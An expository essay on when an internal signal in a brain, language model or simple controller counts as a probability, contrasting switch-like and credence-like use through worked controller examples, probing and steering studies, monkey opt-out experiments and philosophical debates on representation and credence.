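# When an internal signal is used as a probability: from simple switches to flexible degrees of confidence

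## Probability-like signals and two ways of using them

A probability-like signal is a measurable state inside a system whose value rises and falls with the probability of something. The system may be a brain, an artificial neural network or a much simpler device. Kiani and Shadlen recorded from monkeys that could decline a choice when unsure, and found neurons in the parietal cortex whose firing tracked the animal's uncertainty. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) discusses this result in its account of how brains handle uncertainty. Language models also contain such signals.

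How a system uses such a signal is a separate question. The signal may only trigger one fixed response, as a relay closes a circuit. Or it may work more like a person's degree of confidence, which affects many decisions, counts for more or less depending on the stakes, and changes with new evidence.

For example, suppose a machine has a part that sometimes goes bad, and its controller stores a number r, an estimate of the probability that the part is faulty. Controller A stops the machine whenever r exceeds 0.5 and uses r for nothing else. Controller B uses r to calculate the average cost of stopping and of running, then chooses the cheaper option. B also uses r to decide whether to order an inspection at the next service, and it revises r after a reading from a second gauge.

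Suppose r is 0.3. Stopping costs 10, whether or not the part is faulty. Running costs nothing if the part is sound and 40 if it is faulty (a missed fault). The expected loss from running is the probability of a missed fault times its cost, or 0.3 × 40 = 12. That is more than 10, so B stops the machine. A keeps it running, because 0.3 is below 0.5. If a missed fault cost only 20, the expected loss from running would fall to 6, and B would keep the machine running too.

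At this lower price, nobody could tell the two controllers apart by watching the machine start and stop. By B's calculation, running costs more than stopping only if r × 20 is more than 10, which means r is above 0.5, and that is also A's rule. At the higher price they differ, but only over a middle range of r. Both still run the machine at 0.1 and stop it at 0.6. B's stopping point changes with the costs, by a formula that a later section derives, while A's stays where the builder set it. The builder may well have chosen 0.5 by doing a calculation like B's once, in which case A contains only the result.

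A's way of using r is *switch-like use*, or use as a relay. B's is *credence-like use*.

### The basic terms

The number r is an *internal state*. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, uses this term for any measured state of a system, whether or not it counts as a representation. An example is the activation of one hidden unit in a neural network. A *downstream computation* is any later process that takes the state as input. There is one in A, the comparison with 0.5, and at least three in B.

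A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is 80% confident that some possibility holds, and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences in a full set of rival possibilities should add up to 1, so anyone with a credence of 0.3 in "faulty" should have 0.7 in "sound". Calling B's use of r credence-like describes what B does with a number and leaves open whether B believes anything.

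Three more terms help explain where a number like 0.3 comes from. Suppose that one part in ten is faulty, and that 54% of faulty parts and 14% of sound parts vibrate hard. These assumptions form a *generative model*, which describes how hidden causes (here the fault) produce observations (here the vibration). The *prior* is the probability of a fault before the evidence comes in, here 0.1, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Among 1,000 machines, 100 have a faulty part and 54 of those vibrate hard, while 900 have a sound part and 126 of those vibrate hard. So 54 of the 180 machines that vibrate hard have a fault, and the posterior for each of the 180 is 54/180, or 0.3. When the second gauge gives a reading, 0.3 serves as the new prior.

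Here the posterior is a pair of numbers, 0.3 and 0.7. For a quantity such as the speed of an approaching car, the running example of Lippl and colleagues, it is a curve that spreads probability over many possible speeds. A system can also arrive at the right posterior without storing the generative model. For example, a controller could simply have learned to output 0.3 at hard vibration.

*Calibration* is the match between a signal's values and actual frequencies. If r is calibrated, the part is faulty on about 30% of the occasions when r reads 0.3. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google DeepMind language model, to state its confidence in answers to trivia questions. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers was 0.12, which they consider reasonably good calibration.

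How well calibrated a signal is does not determine whether its use is credence-like. A's r could be perfectly calibrated and still only trip the stop. If B's r were always too low because someone had underestimated how many parts are faulty, B would still weigh it against the costs. Lippl and colleagues make this point with the example of a pedestrian who has only crossed city streets and so underestimates how fast cars go on a country road. The pedestrian's reasoning from this wrong assumption may still follow the rules of probability.

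A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity out of a network's internal states. An engineer who did not know which wire in the controller carried r could record the voltage on every wire, note which parts later turned out faulty, and fit a weighted sum of the voltages that predicts the fault. In *activation steering*, a researcher adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers, one for each unit in a layer) to a network's activations and sees how its behaviour changes. The equivalent for the controllers is adding a number to r. If a missed fault means a loss of 40, raising r from 0.2 to 0.3 makes B stop, because the expected loss from running rises from 8 to 12. The same change has no effect on what A does. Kumaran and colleagues added such vectors in Gemma at the line break right after the model's answer, and the confidence the model then stated rose or fell accordingly.

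### Three questions and four criteria

Much of the confusion about internal signals comes from treating three questions as one: whether the signal varies with a probability, whether anything downstream uses it, and whether anything downstream uses it as a probability.

It is easy to show that an internal state varies with a probability. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2014), in *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors*, discusses monkeys that judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting. Firing in one region of the monkey's cortex carries information about how probable each direction is. But it also carries information about the pattern of light on the retina, the number of dots that move together and where the monkey is about to look, so correlation alone does not single out the probabilities.

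Whether anything uses the state is a causal question. Baker and colleagues distinguish four things that people often conflate: a state may carry information, the information may be relevant to the system's goals, it may be in a format that later processes could read, and those processes may actually read it. A state can meet the first three conditions without any process reading it.

Even when a state has effects, they may be the wrong kind. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a set of replies to reviewers of a book of the same name, Shea notes that a state's sensitivity to probability may have downstream consequences that are irrelevant to the computation. If the wire that carries r warms slightly as r rises, and the warmth starts a cooling fan, then r affects the fan, but the fan plays no part in how the controller deals with faults.

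Controller A is a harder case than the fan because it does use r, and for a sensible purpose. But A does not need r to be a probability. If we replace r with its square and lower the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.25, A stops the machine on exactly the same occasions, because the same cases lie above the cut-off. B's calculation, however, depends on r being on the scale of probabilities. When r is 0.3, its square is 0.09, so the calculated loss from running falls from 12 to 3.6 and B runs a machine that it should stop.

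Nobody has a wiring diagram that shows this as clearly for a brain or a large network, so researchers have to infer it from signs. The following chapters test four of these signs.

A credence should be available to several computations, as when B uses the same r to decide whether to stop and whether to inspect. Its effect should also depend on context, above all on the stakes, so that the same 0.3 leads B to stop at one price and to run at another. Finally, a credence should combine with other information, as r does when the second gauge gives a reading.

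The remaining criterion is that the signal should not depend on what caused the uncertainty. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of an observer who judges the tilt of a striped pattern. Low contrast makes the observer less sure of the tilt, so in an experiment that varies only contrast, a neuron that responds only to contrast will appear to track uncertainty. To tell whether it tracks contrast or uncertainty, the experimenter has to hold contrast fixed and change the uncertainty in another way. The same ambiguity arises with the controllers. Hard vibration may raise the probability of a fault to 0.3, and so may old age in a part that runs smoothly. If r reads 0.3 in both cases, B can treat them alike without a record of the cause. A signal that followed only vibration would miss the risk in the old part.

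These criteria overlap with existing proposals but are not identical to any of them. Lippl and colleagues define a probabilistic representation by two properties, invariance to the source of the uncertainty and consistent use across tasks. Walker and colleagues ask whether neural activity changes with uncertainty, still does so when other features are held fixed, is unaffected by irrelevant features, and affects behaviour. The criteria here focus on reuse and combination because these are what a probability is useful for. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, note among other advantages of probabilistic codes that different circuits can share them flexibly and that they help a system merge information when viewing conditions vary.

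A signal may meet some of the criteria and fail others. For example, a third controller might stop the machine when r passes 0.5 and order an inspection when r passes 0.2, with both cut-offs permanently fixed. It would use r in two computations, neither of which takes the stakes into account. Walker and colleagues describe their own criteria as graded, and the criteria here are graded too.

### Reading "confidence" out of a network

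This matters when people read a number out of a network and call it the network's confidence, as in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026). Its confidence probe takes a language model's hidden states (the activations of its inner layers) at each step of a problem and outputs a probability that the final answer will be correct. These probabilities are well calibrated on problems held back from training, which may be enough for deciding which answers a person should check. But every confidence score in the work is an output of the probe, and even accurate scores don't show whether the language model itself uses such a quantity.

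A system might not have calculated the probability that a probe reads from its internal states. Kalburge and Lengyel call this problem the readout fallacy. A powerful enough probe can calculate a posterior from states that only preserve the raw input. If a controller stored the vibration record and did nothing with it, an engineer's probe could still extract 0.3 from the record, but the probe would have done the calculation.

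The experiments on Gemma show that a signal can be readable at a position without being used there. Kumaran and colleagues could decode the model's confidence at several positions where steering had no effect on the confidence it stated. One of these was immediately after the line break, although steering worked well at the line break itself. Just before the answer begins, a simple probe accounted for about a fifth of the variation in stated confidence, compared with roughly three quarters at the line break. But when the researchers steered, replaced or averaged out the activations just before the answer, stated confidence shifted no more than it did at a control position.

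A model may also have more than one internal signal that could count as its confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction a probe uses to read a model's accuracy is nearly at right angles to the direction behind its stated confidence, so pushing along one should barely affect the other. By contrast, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) concludes that internal confidence signals do drive Gemma's decisions to withhold an answer, and that stated confidence and a calibrated score each capture only part of the model's internal confidence.

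The same word can therefore describe a number that drives a decision or a number that only the probe's owner reads, and we should expect different things from each. If someone reads 0.3 off controller A and then raises the penalty for a missed fault from 20 to 40, hoping to make the machine more cautious, it will run exactly as before.

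## Why carrying information about probability is not enough

In the statistical sense, a state carries information about a condition whenever the condition is more or less probable given the state than without it. The controllers' number r carries information about faults in this sense, but also about how hard the machine vibrates, how old the part is and how soon someone will have to call an engineer. A green leaf carries information about past sunlight. Baker and colleagues add that on this test every effect represents its causes and every cause represents its effects. Carrying information is therefore not enough for having a credence, because leaves would then have credences about the weather.

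### Skyrms and Shea on the content of a signal

The philosopher Brian Skyrms nevertheless thought that information was enough, if it was described fully. His *Signals* (2010) studies games in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on it. Philosophers had usually treated a signal's content as a proposition, which rules out some states of the world. Skyrms replaced the proposition with a list of numbers, the *informational content vector*, which has one entry for each state, recording how much the signal raises or lowers that state's probability.

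Each entry is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. For the controllers, hard vibration raises the probability of "faulty" from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers that of "sound" from 0.9 to 0.7. In base 2, the entries are log(0.3/0.1) = 1.58 and log(0.7/0.9) = −0.36. A signal that ruled out a fault would have minus infinity as its first entry, so the traditional proposition is a special case.

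Shea agrees that a pattern of firing across many neurons can stand for a whole probability distribution even though it has no separate parts for the possibilities and their probabilities, and that Skyrms's vectors allow for such contents. But Shea rejects the argument that information determines content, which he reconstructs from two premises. He accepts the first, that the probabilities of the states of the world, together with what senders and receivers are likely to do, determine all the information a signal carries. He rejects the second, that this information determines what the signal means.

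The reason is how neuroscientists assign contents in practice. In the moving-dots task from the previous section, the firing of a monkey's neurons correlates with many things. Researchers choose the correlate that explains how the monkey earns nearly as much juice as its evidence allows. Through learning, the monkey's brain came to work this way because doing so earned juice. So reward helps determine the content, but it is not among the probabilities in the first premise.

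To show that this matters, Shea considers a rival assignment in which the neurons at every stage represent only the eye movement that will earn the reward. Even the earliest stage correlates slightly with that movement, but it would represent the movement very inaccurately, which would not explain why the monkey does so well.

The same reasoning applies to r, which correlates with both vibration and faults. Faults are the reason stopping the machine saves money. If someone fitted the controller to a machine in which hard vibration was harmless, r would still correlate with vibration, but stopping the machine would no longer save money.

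Skyrms's vectors also don't distinguish controller A from controller B. When r is 0.3, its vector over "faulty" and "sound" is the same in both. Even the square of r carries that vector, because the square is 0.09 exactly when r is 0.3. Signals also carry information about what the receiver will do, as Skyrms could reply, and A and B act differently. But a full record of what each controller does at each value of r still leaves out why doing it is beneficial.

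Shea notes that Skyrms allows for a further kind of meaning that depends on a signal's purpose, but only in addition to the meaning the signal already gets from the information it carries.

Shea points out that if rewards never vary, success cannot show whether a signal is used as a probability or as an expected reward (probability times the size of the reward). In the dot experiment, every direction earned the same reward, so the two distributions had the same shape and either would explain the monkey's success. Other experiments had found that relative rewards strongly affect neurons in the same region, which suggests expected reward, although later work linked these neurons' activity to how much a stimulus stands out.

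### Three levels of use

Baker and colleagues sort existing notions of representation into three levels, according to how much each one requires of a state. They use the four aspects from the previous section: carrying information, being useful, having a usable format and actually being used. They do not try to settle which account of content is right.

| Level | What makes a state a representation | A typical test | What the test leaves open |
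|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | It depends statistically on something | Correlate the state with that thing | Which of its many correlates matters |
| 2. Usability | Its information is relevant to the system's goals, in a readable format, or both | Train a simple decoder on the state | Whether anything in the system reads it |
| 3. Use | It has effects on later processing or behaviour | Change the state and watch what follows | What exactly the state represents |

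Useful information is not always in a format that is easy to read. Signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, which is useful for many tasks, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. Conversely, the texture of a maze wall might be easy to read from a rat's neurons but useless to the rat while it looks for the way to the food. This information becomes useful if the rat decides to climb out instead.

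A signal at Level 1 cannot be mistaken. Suppose an electrical outlet that looks like a face excites a brain region that normally responds to faces. At Level 1, the activity correctly carries the information "face or face-like object". We can call it a mistake only if we assume that the region's function is to detect people. Calibration depends on a similar assumption. If r is 0.3 for a group of parts and 60% of them are faulty, r is wrong as a probability of a fault but may still be an accurate measure of vibration.

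Level 3 requires interventions. Researchers have changed monkeys' judgements of motion by manipulating MT, a region of visual cortex. For a language model, showing that a state correlates with a concept is enough for Level 2, but Level 3 requires showing that changing the state predictably changes the output.

Baker and colleagues think the higher levels are not always better. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound stores a pattern that hardly affects their behaviour until they learn the language. Level 3 does not capture that pattern, so Level 2 is the better tool. But researchers often have a higher-level notion in mind than their evidence supports. In an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some respondents placed their thinking at a higher level than their publications, and none did the reverse.

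Sometimes the user of a state is outside the system. Baker and colleagues give the example of a security device that recognises people by their brain waves. The device uses the pattern only to identify the person, regardless of what the activity does for the brain. Someone who uses a probe to read a language model's confidence may likewise be using the model's internal activity regardless of what it does for the model.

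Controllers A and B both use r, so r is a Level 3 state in each, and the levels do not distinguish the controllers.

### The relay objection

Having an effect on behaviour is still a weak requirement. Baker and colleagues mention that a stroke could change how a frog snaps at prey, and so could an experimenter who stimulated the right neurons and made the frog hallucinate a worm. Only the hallucination affects behaviour through what the neurons represent.

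William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) bases a general objection on this kind of gap. Ramsey argues that many of the states scientists call representations respond reliably to some condition and pass the effect along, which makes them causal relays. A gun's firing pin likewise passes the effect of the trigger on to the cartridge, and nobody thinks it represents the trigger. In his view, calling such a state a representation adds nothing to the explanation of how the system works.

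The objection fits controller A well. It stops the machine because r passes 0.5 and a contact closes. This explanation does not mention probability. We need probability only to explain why the arrangement works as well as it does, or why the builder chose 0.5.

A defender of the objection could correctly say that B is also a chain of causes, with one voltage multiplying another. But we can't predict what B will do at a price of 40 from a list of which voltages led to which actions at a price of 20. Someone who knows that B treats r as the probability of a fault can work out its behaviour at untried prices, so describing r as a probability helps explain what B does.

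Ruth Millikan's account of simple signals is more favorable to A. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call both indicates that there is food and brings them running. Millikan named such signals *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, because they describe and command at the same time. She considers them more basic than signals that only describe or only command. On this view, A's stop signal is a primitive representation that means both "fault likely" and "stop".

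Separating the description from the command takes more machinery, because the system has to combine the description with goals stored elsewhere, as B combines r with the costs. So Ramsey and Millikan may disagree about whether A's signal should be called a "representation", but neither has reason to attribute a degree of confidence to A.

### Pea plants and the mere sensitivity challenge

Ned Block's challenge goes further because it applies to systems that respond flexibly to uncertainty. In *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, Block (2018) uses peas as a counterexample to argue that a system can be sensitive to uncertainty without representing uncertainty or anything else. One of his targets is brain-imaging work, described in a later section, that decodes a person's uncertainty from visual cortex.

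Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh grew pea plants with their roots split between two pots. When one pot was richer in nutrients, the plants grew more roots there. The researchers then gave both pots the same average nutrient concentration, but kept it constant in one and varied it over time in the other. According to the University of Oxford's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to ‘gamble’* (2016), the plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 grams per litre or higher.

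Theories of risk predict this reversal. The Oxford release compares the plants to a stranded traveller who needs $900 to get home and must choose between a certain $800 and a coin toss for $1,000. The toss is worth only $500 on average, but it is the only option that could get the traveller home. Similarly, a plant that would starve on the average supply has little to lose by taking a risk, while a plant that is doing well has no reason to take one.

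The peas are a hard case because they seem to meet one of the criteria for credence-like use. The effect of variability on root growth depends on the plant's circumstances, much as the effect of r on B depends on the costs. Yet peas have no nervous system, and Block notes that nobody has found a representation of uncertainty in them. Unless someone does, Block considers any talk of plants monitoring uncertainty to be "as if" talk.

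A simple rule could produce a reversal of this kind. Suppose a root's growth depends only on the nutrients around it at the moment, and that 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of nutrient produce 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8 units of growth. In a constant pot with 1 unit of nutrient, the root grows by 1. In a pot that alternates between 0 and 2 units, it grows by 2 on average, so it grows more in the variable pot. When the average is 3 units, it grows more in the constant pot, by 7 units compared with an average of 6 in a pot that alternates between 2 and 4. The preference reverses even though nothing in this imaginary plant keeps track of variability.

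Real peas are probably more complicated. Kacelnik told The Wire, an Indian news site, that nutrients affect both the individual root and the whole plant, and that the two effects must combine to produce the response, though the details are unknown. Shemesh guessed that the plants have a set of simple rules of the form "if X happens, do Y". Either way, behaviour that changes sensibly with the stakes is weaker evidence when we know nothing about the state behind it.

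The brain studies do look for such a state, but Gross explains in *Probabilistic Representations in Perception* why this does not answer Block. Suppose biologists found a substance in peas that steered root growth and whose level tracked how variable the nutrients were. Many people would still hesitate to say that it represented variability. So the challenge also applies to internal states that cause a system's behaviour.

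Block's second argument concerns what the brain studies measured. The researchers describe it as uncertainty in the cortex, but Block would describe it as competition between groups of neurons that favour different answers. Such competition need not represent probabilities, just as a strong wrestler will probably win a match without anything in the match representing probabilities. Gross replies that if the degree of competition enters into the same computations as probabilities would, and in the same way, Block has only renamed the probabilities. If it enters into different computations, Block needs to provide a model detailed enough to compare with the data.

 

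The dispute is still open. In a joint paper, two sceptics and two proponents of the claim that perception is probabilistic report substantial disagreement about what it means and how to test it (Rahnev, Block and colleagues, 2021).

### Gross's first reply: a condition for representing

Gross's first reply to the mere sensitivity challenge is that some internal states do more than respond to probabilities. He relies on a criterion from Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. A component of a system represents a condition if it carries "exploitable, unmediated explanatory, correlational information" about that condition and the system has a task function. A task function is an outcome that the system produces reliably in varied circumstances and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has helped to stabilise.

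*Correlational information* requires only that the state changes the probability of the condition. To be *exploitable*, the correlation has to extend across a range of states and conditions for a single reason, as when each state in a set correlates with a different colour. The information is *explanatory* if the state's carrying it helps to explain how the system came to perform its task, or how it performs the task so reliably. It is *unmediated* if that explanation does not rest on a more basic correlation. A neuron in a frog's brain correlates with both patterns of light on the eye and flies, but it is the correlation with flies that explains how the frog gets fed.

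Gross thinks the states in visual cortex plausibly meet this condition. They carry information about how probable the eye's signals are given each possible stimulus, and this helps explain why the visual system does its job well. Anyone who still thinks these states are merely sensitive to probabilities, rather than representing them, needs a different account of representation that excludes these states.

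The condition also separates the two controllers, if we suppose each got its settings by trial and error. A's success depends on faults being common when r is above 0.5. The difference between 0.2 and 0.3 never affects what A does, so it doesn't help explain that success, and A's signal represents at most that a fault is likely. B's low losses depend on the exact value of r, because B multiplies it by a cost. But the condition may be too broad for some people. If the imagined substance in peas helped to explain why natural selection favoured the plants' way of growing, it might meet the condition too.

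### Gross's second reply: probability as strength

Gross's other reply gives up the claim that anything represents a probability. A person who is 0.7 confident that it is cold has a thought about the weather, and 0.7 is the strength with which they hold it. A person who believes that the probability of cold is 0.7 has a thought about a probability, which they may hold firmly or hesitantly. Philosophers use *content* for what a thought is about and *attitude* for the way a person holds it.

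A person's credence can vary separately from the probability it is about. In Block's example, a person has a credence of 0.9 that a certain particle's probability of decay is 0.1. Believing something about a probability also requires the concept of probability, whereas young children and some animals can arguably be more or less sure of things without it.

Gross argues that if the probability lies in the attitude, the mere sensitivity challenge no longer applies. The visual state already represents something, such as the tilt of a line, and the state's role in the system settles how strongly the system holds that content. There is no further question about whether the strength is "really" represented. This reply therefore depends entirely on the state's role. A number that only trips a switch has too limited a role to count as a strength of confidence, so this reply needs evidence of flexible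 use even more than the first one does.

Gross does not choose between the two views. The attitude view requires less sophistication, but evolution could have built representations of probability into vision, at least for simple features such as tilt. The content view seems to need facts that the representations can match or fail to match. Some probabilities have such facts. For example, the 54% in B's generative model is about how often faulty parts vibrate hard, and counting can show that it is wrong. It is harder to say what fact the updated 0.3 is about, since the part in this machine is either faulty or sound. B might therefore have the 54% as content and the 0.3 as strength.

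### Are credences thoughts about probability?

Philosophers are having the same argument about people. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz, 2025) defends the view that every credence is a thought about *evidential probability*, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. On this view, to be 50% confident that a package has arrived is to have a thought whose content is that its arrival is 50% probable.

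This view would explain why credences should obey the rules of probability. Someone who is 75% confident that it will rain and 75% confident that it will not would have inconsistent thoughts. Critics reply that this explanation first requires showing that our everyday notion of probability obeys those rules. The view also handles complicated thoughts, such as that a package has probably arrived if the postman is at least twice as likely to be back from holiday as the post office is to have lost it. The probabilities here are inside the "if" clause, where a single degree of strength cannot represent them.

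The main objection uses a person called Amy, who knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of a certain enormous prime number, 2 to the power 82,589,933 minus 1, is 1 or 3. Amy also knows that this digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9. Her evidence settles the answer, since it is a matter of arithmetic, but she has not done the sum. She may reasonably be 50% confident that the package has arrived. Yet she does not believe that the evidential probability is 50%, because she knows that it is either 0 or 100%. (It is 100%. The last digits of the powers of two repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, which makes the last digit of this prime 1.)

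Lennertz answers that Amy *accepts* that the probability is 50% without believing it. People accept things for a particular inquiry. For example, someone might use Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land while believing that Einstein's theory is true. Amy's acceptance guides her bets and her decision about whether to ask a neighbour to fetch the package. Lennertz leaves open whether it counts as a credence or only resembles one.

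Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, rejects the whole approach. A credence measures how confident someone is, as their bets and other choices reveal. Perhaps people's confidence ought to match the support that their evidence gives, but that rule relates two different things. We can make sense of someone who bets heavily on a proposition while judging the evidence for it to be weak, which we couldn't do if the credence simply were the judgement about the evidence.

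A more cautious version leaves out evidence and equates having a credence of 0.7 with believing that "the probability is 0.7". Schwarz is willing to grant this as a translation. But such a belief does not describe how the world is, and we may need the notion of credence to explain what the belief is. If so, the translation does not explain credence.

Schwarz adds that the numbers are a convention, since we could also measure confidence from 0 to 100 or with logarithms. Similarly, B could store the square of r without harm if it took the square root before multiplying by the cost. Whether a stored number stands for 0.3 therefore depends partly on what the later steps do with it.

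Most of what B does fits the attitude view. The value of r determines how much weight "faulty" gets against the costs, and a new gauge reading changes that weight. None of this requires B to have a thought about probability. The content view fits systems that can handle a probability without adopting it. Suppose a controller could calculate what it would do if the probability of a fault were 0.5, while its own r stayed at 0.1 and continued to govern the machine. The controller would be reasoning about the 0.5, but its degree of confidence would still be 0.1. Language models can easily produce probabilities without adopting them. For example, a model can write that a character in a story is 70% sure of rain, and the figure need not match any confidence of its own.

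## What one fixed response shows and what changing the stakes adds

If the builder squares both r and the cut-off, controller A behaves as it did before. The same is true for any fixed cut-off and for many rescalings besides squaring.

Suppose a system acts whenever r exceeds a threshold t, and let g be any strictly increasing function, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output. Then g(r) exceeds g(t) exactly when r exceeds t, so a system that acts whenever g(r) exceeds g(t) behaves identically.

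Someone who watches only the actions therefore can't tell whether the system uses r, its square, its logarithm or a thousand times r. They can tell that r was higher whenever the system acted than whenever it didn't, but not how the values rank within either group. Adding a second fixed response, such as ordering an inspection at a threshold of 0.2, divides the values into three groups, but thresholds of 0.04 and 0.25 on the square of r would produce the same groups.

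Noise in the system doesn't change this. If noise pushes r up or down before the comparison, the system may act 20% of the time in one condition and 70% in another. But the argument then applies to the noisy value, which g can rescale in the same way.

### Opting out for a sure reward

In a well-known test of confidence in animals, reported in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) gave two rhesus monkeys the moving-dots task with two opposite directions, showing the dots for 0.1 to 0.9 seconds. A correct answer earned a drink, and a wrong one led to no drink and a short time-out. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared after the dots had gone. Looking at it always earned a smaller drink, on average 0.79 of the full one. The monkeys did not know in advance whether this target would appear, so they had to decide on a direction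 in every trial.

Over 150,558 trials, the monkeys took the sure reward more often when fewer dots moved together or when the dots were visible for less time. They could have done this just by learning that they often get weak motion wrong. But they were also more accurate when they turned the sure reward down than when it wasn't offered, at almost every motion strength and duration. So among equally difficult trials, they could pick out the ones they were likely to get right. This held even when the researchers repeated exactly the same sequence of dots, so the difference must have come from inside the animal. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports the same pattern in two monkeys on a similar task.

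Kiani and Shadlen also recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex involved in choosing eye movements. Each neuron fired more for one direction and less for the other. When the monkey later took the sure reward, firing was in between, even before the offer appeared. The firing varied too little from trial to trial for this to be just an average of high and low trials. In a later experiment, Zylberberg and Shadlen found that shortly before the monkey reports its choice, neurons in this area carry information about whether that choice is correct (*A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, 2025).

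Kiani and Shadlen explain the monkeys' choices with a running total of the evidence. This total and the elapsed time determine the odds that the answer is right, and the monkey takes the sure reward when the logarithm of these odds falls below a fixed criterion. They fitted three parameters to the monkeys' sure choices and to their accuracy when no sure reward was offered. The model then predicted how accurate the monkeys would be after declining the sure reward, and accounted for 95% of the variation across conditions.

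The monkeys' choices are good evidence about how they ranked their trials, but not about the scale they used, because the logarithm of the odds is a strictly increasing function of the probability. A monkey would make the same choices with a cut-off on the probability, the log odds, the expected reward or some combination of firing rates.

We can still check whether the cut-off was a good one. A monkey with probability p of being right can expect p times the full drink from answering. If only the drink matters, the monkey should take the sure reward whenever p is below 0.79. The fitted cut-off was 0.591 in log odds, but the paper does not give the base of the logarithm. In base 10, that is a probability of 0.80, almost exactly the best value, but with natural logarithms it is only 0.64.

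Even a perfect match would not show that the monkeys calculated anything. Kiani and Shadlen adjusted the sure reward so that the monkeys would take it on nearly half of the trials that offered it, and over 200 sessions a monkey could learn by trial and error which cut-off earned more reward. The researchers note that associative learning based on these neurons' firing could produce the opt-outs. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they opt out strategically. In *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making*, an artificial network trained on the task learned a similar pattern of opting out.

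Comparing experiments with different rewards doesn't help much either. In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, the sure reward was about 55% of the full reward. Since a guess is right half the time, a monkey that cared only about juice should opt out only when p is between 0.5 and 0.55. But a mistake also brought a five-second time-out, which raises the best cut-off by an unknown amount. Because this was a newly trained monkey, the comparison also can't show that any one animal would move its cut-off when the rewards changed.

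An animal that does not opt out may still have a signal of uncertainty. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes capuchin monkeys that sorted boxes by pixel density. They used an "intermediate" response effectively but rarely used an "uncertain" one, even when mistakes brought penalties.

### Why a Bayesian description comes cheaply

Kiani and Shadlen's model treats the monkey as calculating a posterior. Lippl and colleagues argue that the success of such a model is not enough to show that the brain does the same, because for almost any behaviour, there is some generative model under which probability theory recommends that behaviour. They call this problem *model indeterminacy*.

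For example, someone might measure a car's speed ten times and take the average without thinking about probability. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and all speeds were equally probable beforehand, then a speed is less probable the larger the sum of its squared distances from the ten measurements. The average makes this sum as small as possible, so it is also the most probable speed, known as the *maximum a posteriori* estimate.

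We can redescribe a penalty as a prior in the same way. Suppose a measurement reads 30 mph on a road where cars usually do 20. To avoid being misled by one bad reading, a programmer chooses the speed z that minimises (z − 30)² + (z − 20)², which gives z = 25. The second term penalises estimates far from 20. The same speed, 25, is also the most probable one for someone whose prior is a normal distribution around 20 with the same spread as the measurement errors. Under mild conditions, we can turn any penalty into a prior by raising e to the power of minus the penalty, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

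The *complete class theorem*, which Lippl and colleagues take from Abraham Wald's 1947 work, extends the problem to decisions. Roughly, a decision rule is the best one for some prior if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some.

Controller A illustrates this. When running a faulty machine costs 40, B stops the machine once r passes 0.25, while A waits until 0.5. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a perfect reasoner who believed that one part in 28 was faulty, instead of one in ten, would do exactly what A does. For r to reach 0.5, the evidence has to multiply the prior odds of 1 to 9 by nine. If the prior odds are 1 to 27, the same evidence gives odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 0.25. The expected loss from running is then 0.25 × 40 = 10, which equals the cost of stopping.

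Some researchers try to avoid the problem by requiring optimal behaviour, so that only a reasoner with the true figure of one in ten would count. Lippl and colleagues object that this excludes too much. Like the pedestrian on the country road, statisticians can reason with probabilities from a wrong model. Chess involves no chance, but it is so complex that a player has to rely on rough probabilities of winning from different positions. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* similarly attributes the mismatch between monkeys' confidence and accuracy in the opt-out task to what the monkeys do not know.

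The requirement also excludes too little, because a flexible enough learner can find the optimal responses to a task without using probabilities. Outside the laboratory, it is often unclear which responses are optimal, since researchers can disagree even about what an animal is trying to maximise.

Lippl and colleagues point out that the classic arguments for probability theory are about consistency. For example, someone whose credences break the rules may accept bets that together guarantee a loss. We can test for consistency by changing the stakes. When running a faulty machine costs 20, A behaves as if one part in ten were faulty, and when it costs 40, as if one in 28 were. But the cost of a missed fault has no bearing on how many parts are faulty. A single prior explains B's behaviour at both costs, but not A's.

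### From costs to a numerical scale

To use this test, we need to know where the threshold should be. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, which means treating an event as true when it is false, and let C_FN be the cost of a miss, which means treating it as false when it is true. Both are the extra cost compared with the right action. If the event has probability r, treating it as true has an expected cost of (1 − r) × C_FP, and treating it as false has an expected cost of r × C_FN. Treating it as true is therefore better when

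r × C_FN > (1 − r) × C_FP.

Adding r × C_FP to both sides gives r × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so the best rule is to treat the event as true when

r > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

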